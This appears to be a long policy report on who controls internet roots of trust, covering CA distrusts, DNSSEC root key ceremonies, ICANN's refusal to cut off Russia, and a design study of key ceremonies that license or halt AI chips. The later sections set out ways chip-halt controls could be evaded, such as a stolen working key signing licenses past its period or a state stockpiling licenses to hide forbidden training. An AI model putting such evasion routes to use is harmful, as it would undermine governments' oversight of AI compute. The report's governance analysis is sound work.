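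Google's policy requires an authority to offer Chrome's users benefits that outweigh the risk of trusting it. An authority that can't explain its mistakes may fail this test even if no attacker has exploited them, so Google did not need to show that anyone had suffered harm.

The method depends on Certificate Transparency logs. An authority writes the start date in each certificate it issues, so it could backdate the certificate. Symantec had once done this for a customer, which the rules did not forbid at the time. Chrome relied on these start dates when it removed Symantec. It now uses the earliest timestamp from the logs, which an authority cannot backdate without help from a log operator.

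A cutoff date leaves false certificates that are already in the logs trusted, so it suits an authority that has become careless but not one whose old certificates may be in an attacker's hands. The remaining risk now ends sooner because industry rules have limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026. When Google first planned Symantec's removal, it had to account for certificates that lasted almost three years or longer.

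### The eMudhra keys

On Saturday, October 17, 2026, a security researcher told Google that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were so predictable that others could work them out, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Anyone who did so could impersonate any website. The fault lay in the random numbers used to generate the keys, so a guarded room or a quorum of keyholders would not have kept them secret.

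The researcher proved the claim by signing a short message with each of the eight private keys. Browser makers could check the signatures with eMudhra's public keys and, unlike in the DigiNotar case, did not have to rely on the company's own account.

Jackson wrote in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Firefox and Chrome regularly download small lists of certificates or keys to reject, so users did not need to install an update or restart. Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which covered every certificate that used them. This mattered because Sectigo had vouched for the same keys, much as other authorities had vouched for DigiNotar.

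Much other software could not block the certificates so quickly. Programming tools such as Go, Python and Node.js often have their own lists of trusted authorities, and many never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. They needed separate updates, and the one for Node.js was still pending on October 20. Even on Apple's computers, which had blocked the certificates, a built-in download tool still accepted them because it used a different list.

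Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root above the certificates, to protect software that copies Mozilla's list but cannot block individual certificates. Users of that software would lose access to some legitimate websites until the sites replaced their certificates. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

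That left one eMudhra root in Chrome. Google and others asked the company how it generated and managed its keys. eMudhra did not answer to Google's satisfaction, but announced that it would stop issuing website certificates worldwide. Chrome would therefore refuse certificates from the remaining root if their earliest log timestamp was later than November 16, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). Google reserved the right to act sooner if it learned of further risks.

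Blocking within hours was a great improvement on 2011, but eMudhra, like DigiNotar, was small. Browser makers have not yet had to block the leaked keys of an authority as widely used as Symantec was. The technical step would take no longer, but far more websites would stop working, and their owners would all need replacement certificates from other authorities at the same time.

### Retiring keys that nobody has misused

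Browser makers also remove trusted keys because of their age or type. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a root loses its trust for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Mozilla is phasing this in, and keys from before 2006 lost that trust in April 2025. Mozilla publishes the dates years ahead, so an authority can introduce a new root and move its customers to it before the old one loses trust.

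Google is allowing much less time for its next change. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 3, 2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type, from March 15, 2027. Google linked the decision to a more urgent effort to prepare the web for quantum computers. Chrome will also support Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that relies on the same kind of compact proof as the public logs, and Google expects authorities to offer them early in 2027.

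Websites that depend on a P-256 authority have 102 days to get a certificate issued under a different type of key. Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning on any that miss the deadline.

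## Do keyholders from many countries make control international?

The root key's outside keyholders come from 17 countries, but the key and the organizations that decide how to use it are all in the United States.

IANA listed 21 active Trusted Community Representatives in November 2026. Three are from the United States, two each from Sweden and the Czech Republic, and one each from 14 other countries, including Brazil, Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and China. Only one of the 14 Crypto Officers, who attend the regular ceremonies, is American.

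The big powers other than the United States are less well represented. China's Jiankang Yao has been a Recovery Key Share Holder since 2010, so Yao's card matters only if ICANN has to rebuild the key from backup. Dmitry Burkov, a Russian, was a Crypto Officer until 2023. A German replaced Burkov, and none of the current representatives or the 12 backups is Russian. Five of the backups are American. IANA has never listed anyone from India.

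None of these keyholders acts for a government. Carlos Martinez Cagnazzo, a Uruguayan engineer who was a Crypto Officer for 15 years, learned of the role through volunteer work on technical mailing lists. In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* (2025), he recalls having to find three well-known people as references. Uruguay's government had no formal part in choosing him and gained no vote. A government that wanted to obstruct a signing through one of its nationals would have to pressure that person.

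### What the keyholders can and cannot do

Martinez Cagnazzo describes a Crypto Officer's job as witnessing the use of the key and confirming that it follows the agreed procedure. A Crypto Officer can also object, refuse to open a deposit box, and publicly report what happened. This makes it hard to misuse the key secretly at a ceremony. It is harder still when the witnesses live in different countries, because a government that could silence an American engineer might find it harder to silence a Chilean one who had flown home.

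The officers have limited power to block a signing by refusing to take part. Three of the seven at a site are enough for a signing, so five would have to refuse, and ICANN could then use the other site or force the boxes open. The officers also can't sign anything on their own or take the key elsewhere.

The keyholders don't make the rules. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025), a policy group of PTI and ICANN representatives makes all critical decisions about DNSSEC operations within ICANN, and ICANN authorizes any organization that takes over the root key. The group invites the public to suggest changes to the practice statement, but ICANN lets the group amend it immediately if the group considers this necessary to prevent a security breach. In a disaster, PTI's management can approve departures from the normal procedure.

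### Whose law applies

The key is in the United States because a contract requires it. Under ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016), PTI must be wholly American-owned and incorporated in California, and must keep its primary operations and systems in the United States. The contract also calls for at least two separate sites there. PTI promises to treat its customers neutrally and without discrimination, but it makes this promise to ICANN, which controls it, and no foreign government is a party to the contract.

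California law governs the practice statement. A clause in the statement allows PTI to disclose confidential information if it believes in good faith that a subpoena or similar legal process requires it. A court seems very unlikely to demand the root key in a civil case, but the clause also covers signatures for future quarters, which are ordinary files that staff could copy.

American courts have had one notable chance to interfere with the root zone. In 2014, victims of attacks linked to Iran tried to seize the country's .ir domain from ICANN to collect large judgments they had won against the Iranian state. ICANN resisted, with the support of the United States government, and a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in 2016, largely because a seizure would have harmed third parties. Although the outcome favored neutrality, an American court decided whether Iran kept its domain.

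### The American role before and after 2016

Other countries worried about American control before the root key existed. At a 2007 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, the head of the largest national domain registry and a representative of Brazil's internet steering committee objected to a single entity holding the key, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics. The group's *Securing the Root* (2007) proposed having several non-governmental organizations hold it, partly to dilute American political oversight.

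The next year, VeriSign made a similar proposal, to divide control among the 12 organizations that run the root servers (Kane, 2008). A separate custodian would keep the key safe but would be unable to use it. *VeriSign wants to share small part of …* (2008) reported that five of the 12 would have to approve a new zone signing key, and that there were strong reservations abroad about American plans to keep the master key. Nine of the 12 were American, including three that were parts of the United States government, though Kane described the group as neutral and spread over several countries.

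Both plans would have given shares to organizations, which have lawyers, budgets and the legal protection of their home countries, but the system ICANN built gives shares to individuals.

When that system started in 2010, ICANN ran it "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to a practice statement quoted in the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had hired ICANN to perform the IANA functions. NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* made ICANN responsible for generating, publishing and using the root key, in collaboration with NTIA and Verisign.

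NTIA's power over ICANN came from being its customer. According to BTW Media's *The IANA stewardship transition and the vanishing counterparty*, NTIA could inspect ICANN's performance, change the requirements of the next contract, decline to renew, or hold a competition to replace ICANN. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* said the contract arguably gave the US government more influence over the domain name system than any other government had.

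In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role, and the contract ended on September 30, 2016. Several bodies now do parts of NTIA's job. A committee of customers monitors PTI's performance, review teams examine its work every few years, and ICANN has a procedure for moving the functions to a different operator. BTW Media considers this a real replacement for NTIA, but one split among several bodies, so no single outside body can decide alone whether PTI continues.

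Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* notes that the transition deliberately left ICANN's legal home unchanged. The United States gave up its powers as ICANN's customer but kept those any country has over organizations on its territory. It can pass laws that bind ICANN, impose sanctions that ICANN must obey, and decide who gets a visa to attend a ceremony.

Russia still calls for the "internationalization" of internet governance. ICANN replies that governments, international organizations and many others have long shaped the system together. This fairly describes how ICANN makes domain name policy, but it doesn't address the complaint about where the key is kept.

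### The campaign for a site abroad

In April 2025, one of the keyholders, the Australian Crypto Officer George Michaelson, asked for a formal review of whether to place an HSM outside the continental United States, and suggested Geneva or Singapore, where ICANN already has offices. Michaelson made the request in a private capacity, to a team reviewing PTI's work. In *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”*, Michaelson (2025) praises ICANN's staff but says that the wider community has had to accept a choice of location made 15 years earlier that nobody ever discussed substantively in public.

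Adding a third site would cost more and require a new schedule, while replacing one of the existing two would keep the current routine. Michaelson mainly argued that a site abroad would demonstrate independence. The letter also warned that if American visa rules kept too many volunteers away, ICANN might routinely use its pandemic methods and lose trust as a result.

Christopher Hawker made the same case to network operators on a European mailing list. He pointed out in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (2025) that PTI's contract forbids such a move, and he wanted ICANN to change or delete the clause.

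The review team decided the matter was outside its scope and said it would pass Michaelson's comment to the relevant authorities, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025). It is not obvious who those authorities are, and the team itself recommended that ICANN identify which body has authority over DNSSEC policy. ICANN's board approved the team's recommendations in September 2025. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* reports that work has begun on them and on two comments in the team's final report, presumably including Michaelson's. Both key ceremony sites are still in the United States.

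### Ukraine asks ICANN to cut off Russia

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to use the root zone against Russia. Its digital minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, asking ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily, help revoke the certificates of websites that used them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Fedorov argued that Russian websites spread propaganda that had made the invasion possible, and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were preventing people from communicating.

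Marby refused two days later. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* reproduces much of the reply, which rests on three grounds:

- ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions and must stay neutral.
- Its policies don't provide for cutting off a national domain on its own initiative. Its work on these domains mostly consists of checking requests from authorized parties inside the country concerned, so it cannot act on one country's request about another.
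- Breaking these rules would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system.

Most of the internet's technical community supported ICANN. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) opposed the war and backed economic sanctions, but called the request a demand for "institutional suicide". It argued that ICANN's chief executive was not supposed to have the power to make such a decision, which left open who would make it. It also argued that Ukrainian networks could block Russian addresses themselves, and that anyone who wanted to take .ru away from its operators should first propose a general policy, so that other countries' registries could examine how it might hurt them. An open letter on internet sanctions, whose signatories included the founder of Ukraine's own domain registry, concluded that revoking a national domain "disproportionately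 harms civilians", Domain Incite reported.

Some Ukrainians saw neutrality differently. *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions* (Teelucksingh, 2022) quotes a message from Oksana Prykhodko, who wrote from Kyiv under bombardment and complained that ICANN had given Ukraine's networks no real support. Meanwhile, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which runs two of the three domains, quoted Marby's letter with approval.

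If ICANN had agreed to remove .ru, keyholders from 17 countries could not have prevented it. PTI and Verisign could have made the change without using the root key, and the next ceremony would have gone ahead as usual. The volunteer keyholders have no influence over the contents of the root zone. If a halt authority used a separate working key to issue licenses, international keyholders would have no say over those licenses either.

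The episode is good evidence that ICANN will refuse a sympathetic government's request in an emergency, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to the US government. Ukraine could only make a request, whereas a US law or court order would be binding, and the United States did not try to impose one.

A halt authority also couldn't use ICANN's best argument. Marby wrote that ICANN exists to make the internet work, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working." A halt key is meant to stop chips, so its holders would need agreed grounds for using it and a way to recognize requests that fell outside them. Suppose Ukraine had asked the Office in Geneva to halt Russian data centers that were helping to plan missile strikes. The Office would have had to say whether wartime use was a ground for withholding a license.

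### Browser makers and governments

Control over website certificates is even more concentrated. Four American organizations, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, keep the root stores that most of the world's browsers use. No treaty gives them this role, and they have no foreign keyholders. Governments that disliked their decisions have protested, tried to bypass them, built alternatives or passed laws.

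In March 2015, Google discovered unauthorized certificates for several of its domains. An Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, had issued them using signing authority from CNNIC, the organization that runs China's .cn domain. MCS was supposed to sign only for domains it had registered, but it had put the key in a device that intercepts encrypted traffic. Within two weeks, Google and Mozilla decided to reject new CNNIC certificates, though they continued to accept existing ones for a time. CNNIC called Google's decision unacceptable, but the decision stood. CNNIC has also employed Yao, the Chinese keyholder for the root key, but being a root keyholder gives no one a say in what browsers trust.

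China could reasonably ask why Symantec, whose staff also issued an unauthorized certificate for google.com in 2015, remained trusted for another three years. There are good reasons for the different treatment, since an interception device is more dangerous than a test certificate and Symantec was much harder to remove quickly. But Google and Mozilla alone decided how much these differences mattered.

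In July 2019 Kazakhstan tried to bypass the browser makers. Its internet providers told customers to install a root certificate issued by the government, which would allow the government to pose as any website and read what people sent there. The government stopped in August and described the exercise as a test. Later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate, even on the computers of people who had chosen to install it. They did the same, along with Microsoft, after another attempt in December 2020. The companies were protecting users from surveillance, which most people outside the Kazakh government would probably welcome, but they were also overruling a state about its own networks.

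After Russia invaded Ukraine, several Western certificate authorities stopped serving Russian customers, and banks and government agencies risked being left without valid certificates for their websites. In March 2022 Russia's digital ministry began offering free certificates under a new national root. Yandex, a Russian company, added the root to its browser, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Russians who use those browsers must either install the root themselves or see security warnings on the affected sites. Installing it exposes them to the kind of interception that Kazakhstan attempted. Sanctions therefore disrupted Russian certificates, even though ICANN had kept them from affecting Russian domains, and they gave the Russian government a reason to promote a system it controls.

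The European Union's 2024 revision of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification requires browsers to recognize qualified website authentication certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner. EU member states supervise the authorities that issue these certificates. Browser makers may restrict one only as a precaution, when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. They must explain their reasons in writing to the European Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and lets the authority keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the restriction.

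In 2023, hundreds of security researchers objected to the text in an open letter, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They feared that a government could get an authority it supervised to issue certificates for intercepting traffic anywhere in the Union, and that browser makers could not remove that authority. EU institutions replied that the certificates are meant to show who runs a website and do not determine how browsers encrypt traffic. They added a passage to the regulation's preamble stating that browser makers remain free to protect web security, encryption and the checking of domain names with the technology they prefer.

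This answers much of the objection, because browsers can display an owner's identity from a qualified certificate while using their own root stores to secure the connection. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law's binding articles. The DigiNotar case shows the risk, since the supervising state asked browser makers to keep accepting certificates that it could not vouch for. The EU's exception would probably cover a break-in like that one, but it is less clear that it would cover an authority like Symantec or Entrust, where there was no known attack.

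The EU succeeded where the others failed because browser makers don't want to give up the European market. CNNIC could only complain, and Kazakhstan was too small to bargain. Russia could build its own root but couldn't make foreign browsers accept it. A government that disliked a halt key would have fewer options than any of them, because it couldn't install its own root in a chip that someone else made with a fixed trust anchor.

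### Is ICANN a good template for governing AI?

In 2024 Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and trustee of the Internet Society, described ICANN as a "potential model" for AI governance. Sophia Bekele, who founded DotConnectAfrica, an unsuccessful applicant for the .africa domain, attacked the idea in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026). Mok replied that ICANN could not be the model, but that AI governance could learn from it to include more groups, because civil society had a place in ICANN from the beginning and has hardly any in decisions about AI.

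Bekele's argument rests on the Independent Review Process, in which arbitrators hear claims that ICANN has broken its own rules. More than a dozen such cases followed the expansion of top-level domains that began in 2012, and filing one can cost millions of dollars in legal fees. Bekele won a ruling that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws, but did not get the domain. In another case, over .registry, the panel ordered ICANN to pay $235,000 in fees, but according to Bekele the winner's applications for .inc, .llc and .llp remained denied. A dispute over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and ended when it emerged that the company behind it had been dissolved long before.

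Bekele has a personal stake in this argument, and the cases concern the award of new domains rather than custody of the root key. But they are relevant to halt keys, because owners whose chips had stopped by mistake would need a quick ruling and a working license. A finding years later that the Office had broken its rules would do little for them.

Others doubt that AI has anything for a body like ICANN to control. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, a veteran of ICANN working groups, observes that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root. Mark Datysgeld explains in reply that whoever runs the domain name root has real power because everyone needs the same root for names to work everywhere. People can copy an AI model, retrain it and run it on their own hardware. Datysgeld sees the supply of computing power as a possible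 chokepoint but thinks it is unlikely to become so tight that nobody can get around it.

A halt key is meant to create the chokepoint that AI lacks. If nearly all advanced chips accepted only one authority's licenses, that authority would resemble the operator of the domain name root, and ICANN's experience would be much more relevant. Datysgeld's objection would still apply to models small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards.

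The best argument for using ICANN as a template is that its narrow mandate gave it a principled reason to refuse to punish Russia. Bekele agrees that the mandate was rightly limited but draws the opposite conclusion, that a body designed to coordinate names is not equipped to judge conduct. Both points seem right, so ICANN is a reasonable model for the people who guard a halt key but a poor one for those who decide when to use it.

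### What a state could reasonably demand

Suppose Kenya is considering whether to allow chip 7 and thousands like it into its data centers, and the Office has offered to appoint a Kenyan keyholder. Judging by how the DNSSEC root key works, this would give Kenya little more than a reliable witness. Kenya should ask for more before its companies buy the chips, because afterward it would have little to bargain with.

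ICANN's two sites protect against earthquakes and fires, but both are in the United States, so the US government could order both to close. Kenya could ask that the Office keep working copies of the key in at least two countries that are not close allies, so that no single government could seize or close every site. Kenya's keyholder would also need to be able to enter at least one of those countries without relying on a rival's goodwill.

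Kenya should also ask whose courts and sanctions the Office must obey. The Office could be a private nonprofit under its host country's law, as ICANN is, or governments could create it by treaty and give it immunity from the host's courts, which many international organizations in Geneva have. Immunity would protect the Office from the host but would also prevent a Kenyan company from suing it there. Kenya would therefore need the treaty to state the permitted grounds for a halt and create a tribunal that could order new licenses within days.

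To be able to withhold its share, Kenya could insist on keeping it in Nairobi rather than in the Office's own safe, and on using a hardware security module (HSM) that cannot operate without it.

Under halt by order, Kenya could protect its own data centers by withholding its share, provided every command to stop required that share. Under halt by lapse, withholding the share would only help to stop them, so Kenya would need another safeguard, such as enough licenses delivered in advance to last until the tribunal ruled.

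A government that secretly planned to train a forbidden model would also have good reason to ask for such a supply, and the Office could not tell its request from an honest one.

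## Could a key ceremony license AI chips?

A quarterly ceremony could license AI chips under some published designs, but not directly under the most detailed one, Petrie's embedded off-switch. Each license in that design must match a random number the chip has just generated, so licenses can't be signed months ahead the way ICANN signs the root zone's lists of keys. A ceremony could instead authorize a working key that computers would use every day to sign licenses, but a chip without a trusted clock couldn't check whether that authorization had expired.

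Petrie's papers do not discuss key ceremonies. The estimates of signing volume and outage margins, and the suggestions for limiting a working key, are inferences from the designers' figures.

### How the embedded off-switch works

Petrie would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. If enough blocks refuse to do their part, the chip can't produce correct results. Each block follows the same cycle:

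1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the Office in Geneva.
3. If the Office approves, it signs a license for each number and sends the licenses back.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuitry. If the license is valid, the block increases its allowance.
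5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation and stops working if the allowance reaches zero.

The random number is 128 bits long, so a block will almost certainly never repeat one. The owner's network and the rest of the chip only carry the messages, and neither needs to be trusted.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of the chip's area. Fitting them into the layout would be harder, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

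Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block so that a flaw in one kind doesn't unlock the whole chip. The main kind checks ECDSA signatures, and others would use quantum-resistant methods or no cryptography at all. This precaution looks more important now that Google plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys in March 2027. Nobody can update a finished circuit to make such a change, as Google can with its browser.

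Petrie recommends protecting the signing key with hardware security modules, backups and a quorum, which is similar to ICANN's practice. But the paper doesn't explain how a quorum would approve requests that arrive day and night.

### Numbered licenses and guarantee processors

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes an earlier design for offline licensing that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Each license identifies one chip and contains a serial number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The chip accepts a license only if the license's serial number is higher than any the chip has already used. The paper's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

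The Office could sign these licenses in advance because it would know the next serial numbers. Petrie thought that manufacturers could introduce the system within 12 months in the best case, though it would be less resistant to physical attack than dedicated circuits. The 2024 paper also leaves the regulator unspecified, but advises against choosing the chip makers, which might hesitate to refuse a license for fear of bad publicity. The chip makers could still deliver the licenses from their existing servers.

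The signer could also be a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a regulator or a "counterparty" could sign licenses for current chips and make renewal depend on reports of a chip's activity or location. If two countries licensed each other's chips this way, each would hold a halt key for the other's chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, called flexHEG, that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce rules such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. The processor could also block the chip unless it received regular updates, for example every three months. The power to change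 the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

| | 2024 firmware license | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks for permission | Firmware on an existing chip | Thousands of circuits on a new chip | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure |
| What the authority signs | A numbered license for one chip | A license for each block's random number | An update for all devices, or a license for certain owners or tasks |
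| Can it sign months ahead? | Yes | No, unless the blocks number their licenses | Yes, for updates |
| How the lock measures expiry | Clock cycles | Operations | A secure clock or a cycle counter |
| What happens at expiry | The chip stops | The chip stops | The chip stops or falls back to a few permitted uses |

FlexHEG updates are the closest match to a root key ceremony, because the authorities would sign one file for all devices every few months. But this is a slow and blunt way to halt devices. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that if devices need renewal only every three months, their owners can ignore a new rule for that long.

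Disagreement among the signers could also lock down all the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that this could happen if negotiators failed to agree on the next update, and suggests letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. ICANN's keyholders don't face this problem, because they approve a procedure and don't have to agree on a policy.

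To halt one owner's chips, a flexHEG authority would need individual operating licenses as well as general updates. Those licenses would raise the same questions about volume and timing as the embedded off-switch.

### Two billion signatures a day

To show that random numbers would almost never repeat, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day. These figures also show how much work the signing key would have to do:

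1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

The true figure could be higher. Petrie's total for five years is 36 trillion licenses, ten times what these assumptions give. That total would be correct if each chip had 10,000 blocks, which would require about 230,000 signatures a second.

Machines can produce 23,000 signatures a second. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, equipped itself to replace 200 million certificates in a day, which takes 600 million signatures. Aas (2021) reports in *Preparing to Issue 200 Million Certificates in 24 Hours* that each of its HSMs can make about 10,000 signatures a second. Three of them could just keep up with Petrie's chips, though a real system would need spares and extra capacity for peaks. If a data center with 100,000 chips restarted after a power cut, its blocks would send 100 million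 requests at once, and two of these HSMs would take 83 minutes to answer them.

People at a ceremony couldn't approve these licenses one by one, but they could approve many with one signature by using the same kind of hash tree as the public certificate logs. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental system for telling devices the time that uses this method to answer many devices' random numbers with one signature.

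If each AI chip combined its 1,000 blocks' numbers in this way, the Office would have to sign only 2 million times a day, or 23 times a second. Let's Encrypt issued about that many certificates on a normal day in 2021. Petrie also raises the problem that the random numbers add up to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data. Operators of isolated data centers might worry that someone could hide secrets in that data, and a single hash would leave much less room for that.

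The Office could go further and combine the requests from all million chips, so that one signature covered a billion blocks. Each block would then need a short proof that its number was included, and extra circuitry to check that proof. A human quorum could make the signature, but its members would have to meet twice every day. They could read the hash aloud in words, as Verisign's representative does, but they could not tell from it whether every chip in the batch deserved a license.

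Numbered licenses fit a ceremony much better. A million chips using the 2024 design with weekly licenses would need 13 million signatures a quarter, which one of Let's Encrypt's HSMs could make in 22 minutes. The Office would then store the licenses and release them week by week, as IANA did with its extra signatures during the pandemic. To halt chip 7, the Office's staff would stop releasing its licenses. They wouldn't need the keyholders, who would have already signed the whole quarter's supply. A thief who copied the supply could run the chips it covered until their licenses ran out but couldn't license any other chips.

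Petrie also sketches a security block that numbers its licenses in permanent memory instead of generating random numbers. The Office could sign licenses for these blocks in advance too, but it would have far more to sign. Daily licenses for a billion blocks come to 90 billion a quarter, which would take one HSM 104 days to sign. The Office would need many HSMs or a hash tree.

### Authorizing a working key

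The natural way to combine a ceremony with continuous signing is to use two keys, as ICANN and Verisign do. At each quarterly ceremony, the Office's keyholders would use its main key to sign a statement such as "Working key 5 may sign licenses from January 1 to March 31." Computers in Geneva would then use working key 5 to sign the licenses that chips request, and would attach the statement to each one.

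*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, calls the license signing key "the locus of governance authority". With two keys, most of that authority would belong to whoever ran the working key, not to the keyholders.

The working key's HSM would have to be online, so an intruder could use it to sign false licenses, much as an intruder at DigiNotar did with certificates. The Office could reduce the damage by programming the HSM to refuse requests for unregistered chips, or for more work than a chip could do in the time. But the registry would then need as much protection as the key.

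### A deadline that the chip can't read

A stolen zone signing key soon becomes useless, because resolvers check the date. Petrie's security blocks count operations rather than days, and the main version loses its count when the power goes off, so the blocks would have no way to check whether March 31 had passed. If someone copied working key 5 in February, chips would still accept licenses signed with it in June, or five years later. The random number wouldn't prevent this, because it shows only that a license is new, and the thief could sign new licenses with the old key.

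Ladd and Dansarie describe a similar weakness in Roughtime, whose servers use temporary keys that a long-term key authorizes for a set period. Someone who steals a temporary key can misuse it even after that period, by signing false times that fall within it. A device asking for the time may not be able to tell that the answer is false. They propose that each device query at least three servers run by different organizations.

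The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard for checking the state of remote devices, describes three ways to show that a message is recent: synchronized clocks, random numbers, and markers that announce a new period. Any of them could help limit a working key, but each has a serious drawback for AI chips.

**Clocks.** Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have a reliable clock. That seems practical with one processor per enclosure, but much less so with thousands of tiny circuits that each need a clock. The circuits could share one, but then they would all depend on a single part, which Petrie's design is meant to avoid. The clock would also have to keep time while the chip was switched off.

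The main key could sign a random number from each chip to authorize the working key for a limited amount of work. But if a chip did not retain this authorization when it lost power, it would need a new one from the main key. A power cut could then put the chip out of action until the next ceremony, perhaps three months later.

**Period markers.** *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2023) proposes a central service that sends out "time ticks" for devices that don't rely on their own clocks. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026. The Office could apply this idea by numbering its working keys and having each block permanently record the highest number it had received. A block that had recorded key 6 would reject key 5. Four keys a year would use only 20 bits of memory over five years. But the message about key 6 would reach a chip only if the chip's owner delivered it, so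 this method has the same weakness as a command to stop. It would protect chips stolen after the key change, but not chips that never received the message.

It may be better to limit each working key by license number instead of by date. The keyholders would sign a statement such as "Working key 5 may sign licenses 361 to 450 for this batch of chips." If each license allowed one day of work, the key could allow up to 90 days of work on any chip. Someone who stole the key could run a chip that had reached license 430 for only 20 more days, and a chip that had reached 450 would reject the key. These limits would hold even if the owner passed no messages on to the chip.

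This would require blocks with permanent memory and a maximum allowance per license. Without the maximum, the thief could sign one license that lasted for years. *Resourced Authority* proposes building such a limit into the hardware.

Honest owners would face some inconvenience. A chip that spent six months in storage would still need licenses from an old working key, so the Office would have to keep that key or authorize a new one for the old numbers. A chip that restarted often would use up its numbers early, because each restart would reset its allowance to zero.

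### When a working key runs out by accident

Expiry dates also add risk, because staff can forget or mishandle them. Firefox requires signatures on add-ons, the small programs that extend the browser, and Mozilla signs them with the same two-level arrangement. It keeps a root key offline in an HSM and uses it every few years to authorize a working certificate. On May 4, 2019, at about 1:00 UTC, the working certificate expired and most add-ons began to fail.

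Mozilla knew the certificate would expire, but millions of users still lost their add-ons when it did. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) write in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had already generated a replacement and planned to introduce it, but had not foreseen that the expiry would disable add-ons already in use.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains why the repair took so long. An engineer had to drive to the secure site that held the root key. The staff then made several certificates that weren't quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began sending out the fix in just under nine hours, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours after that. Keeping the root key offline protected it from thieves but slowed the repair, even though Mozilla needed only its own staff. An office with keyholders on several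 continents would have taken days to assemble them.

Google had a longer outage in March 2025, when two older models of Chromecast, a device for playing video or music from a phone, stopped working. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* attributes the failure to an expired security certificate. The outage began around March 9, and Google (2025) announced that it had fixed the problem on March 17. People who reset their devices while trying to repair them had to wait up to three days longer. The update could reach only devices connected to the internet.

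The Office could authorize the next working key at least one ceremony early, so that a missed meeting or a faulty certificate wouldn't stop any chips. The spare key would need protection from theft for those extra months.

### How long should a license last?

Longer licenses make accidental outages less likely but deliberate halts slower. Suppose chip 7 renews its license when half its allowance is left. If it renewed just before the Office decided to halt it, it would keep running for the full length of the license. If its connection failed just before it was due to renew, it could run for only half that time. The table applies this rule to a billion blocks, the number in Petrie's example.

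| License length | Longest time a chip could run after a halt decision | Outage that every chip could survive | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 556,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 23,000 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 3.5 days | 3,300 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 770 |
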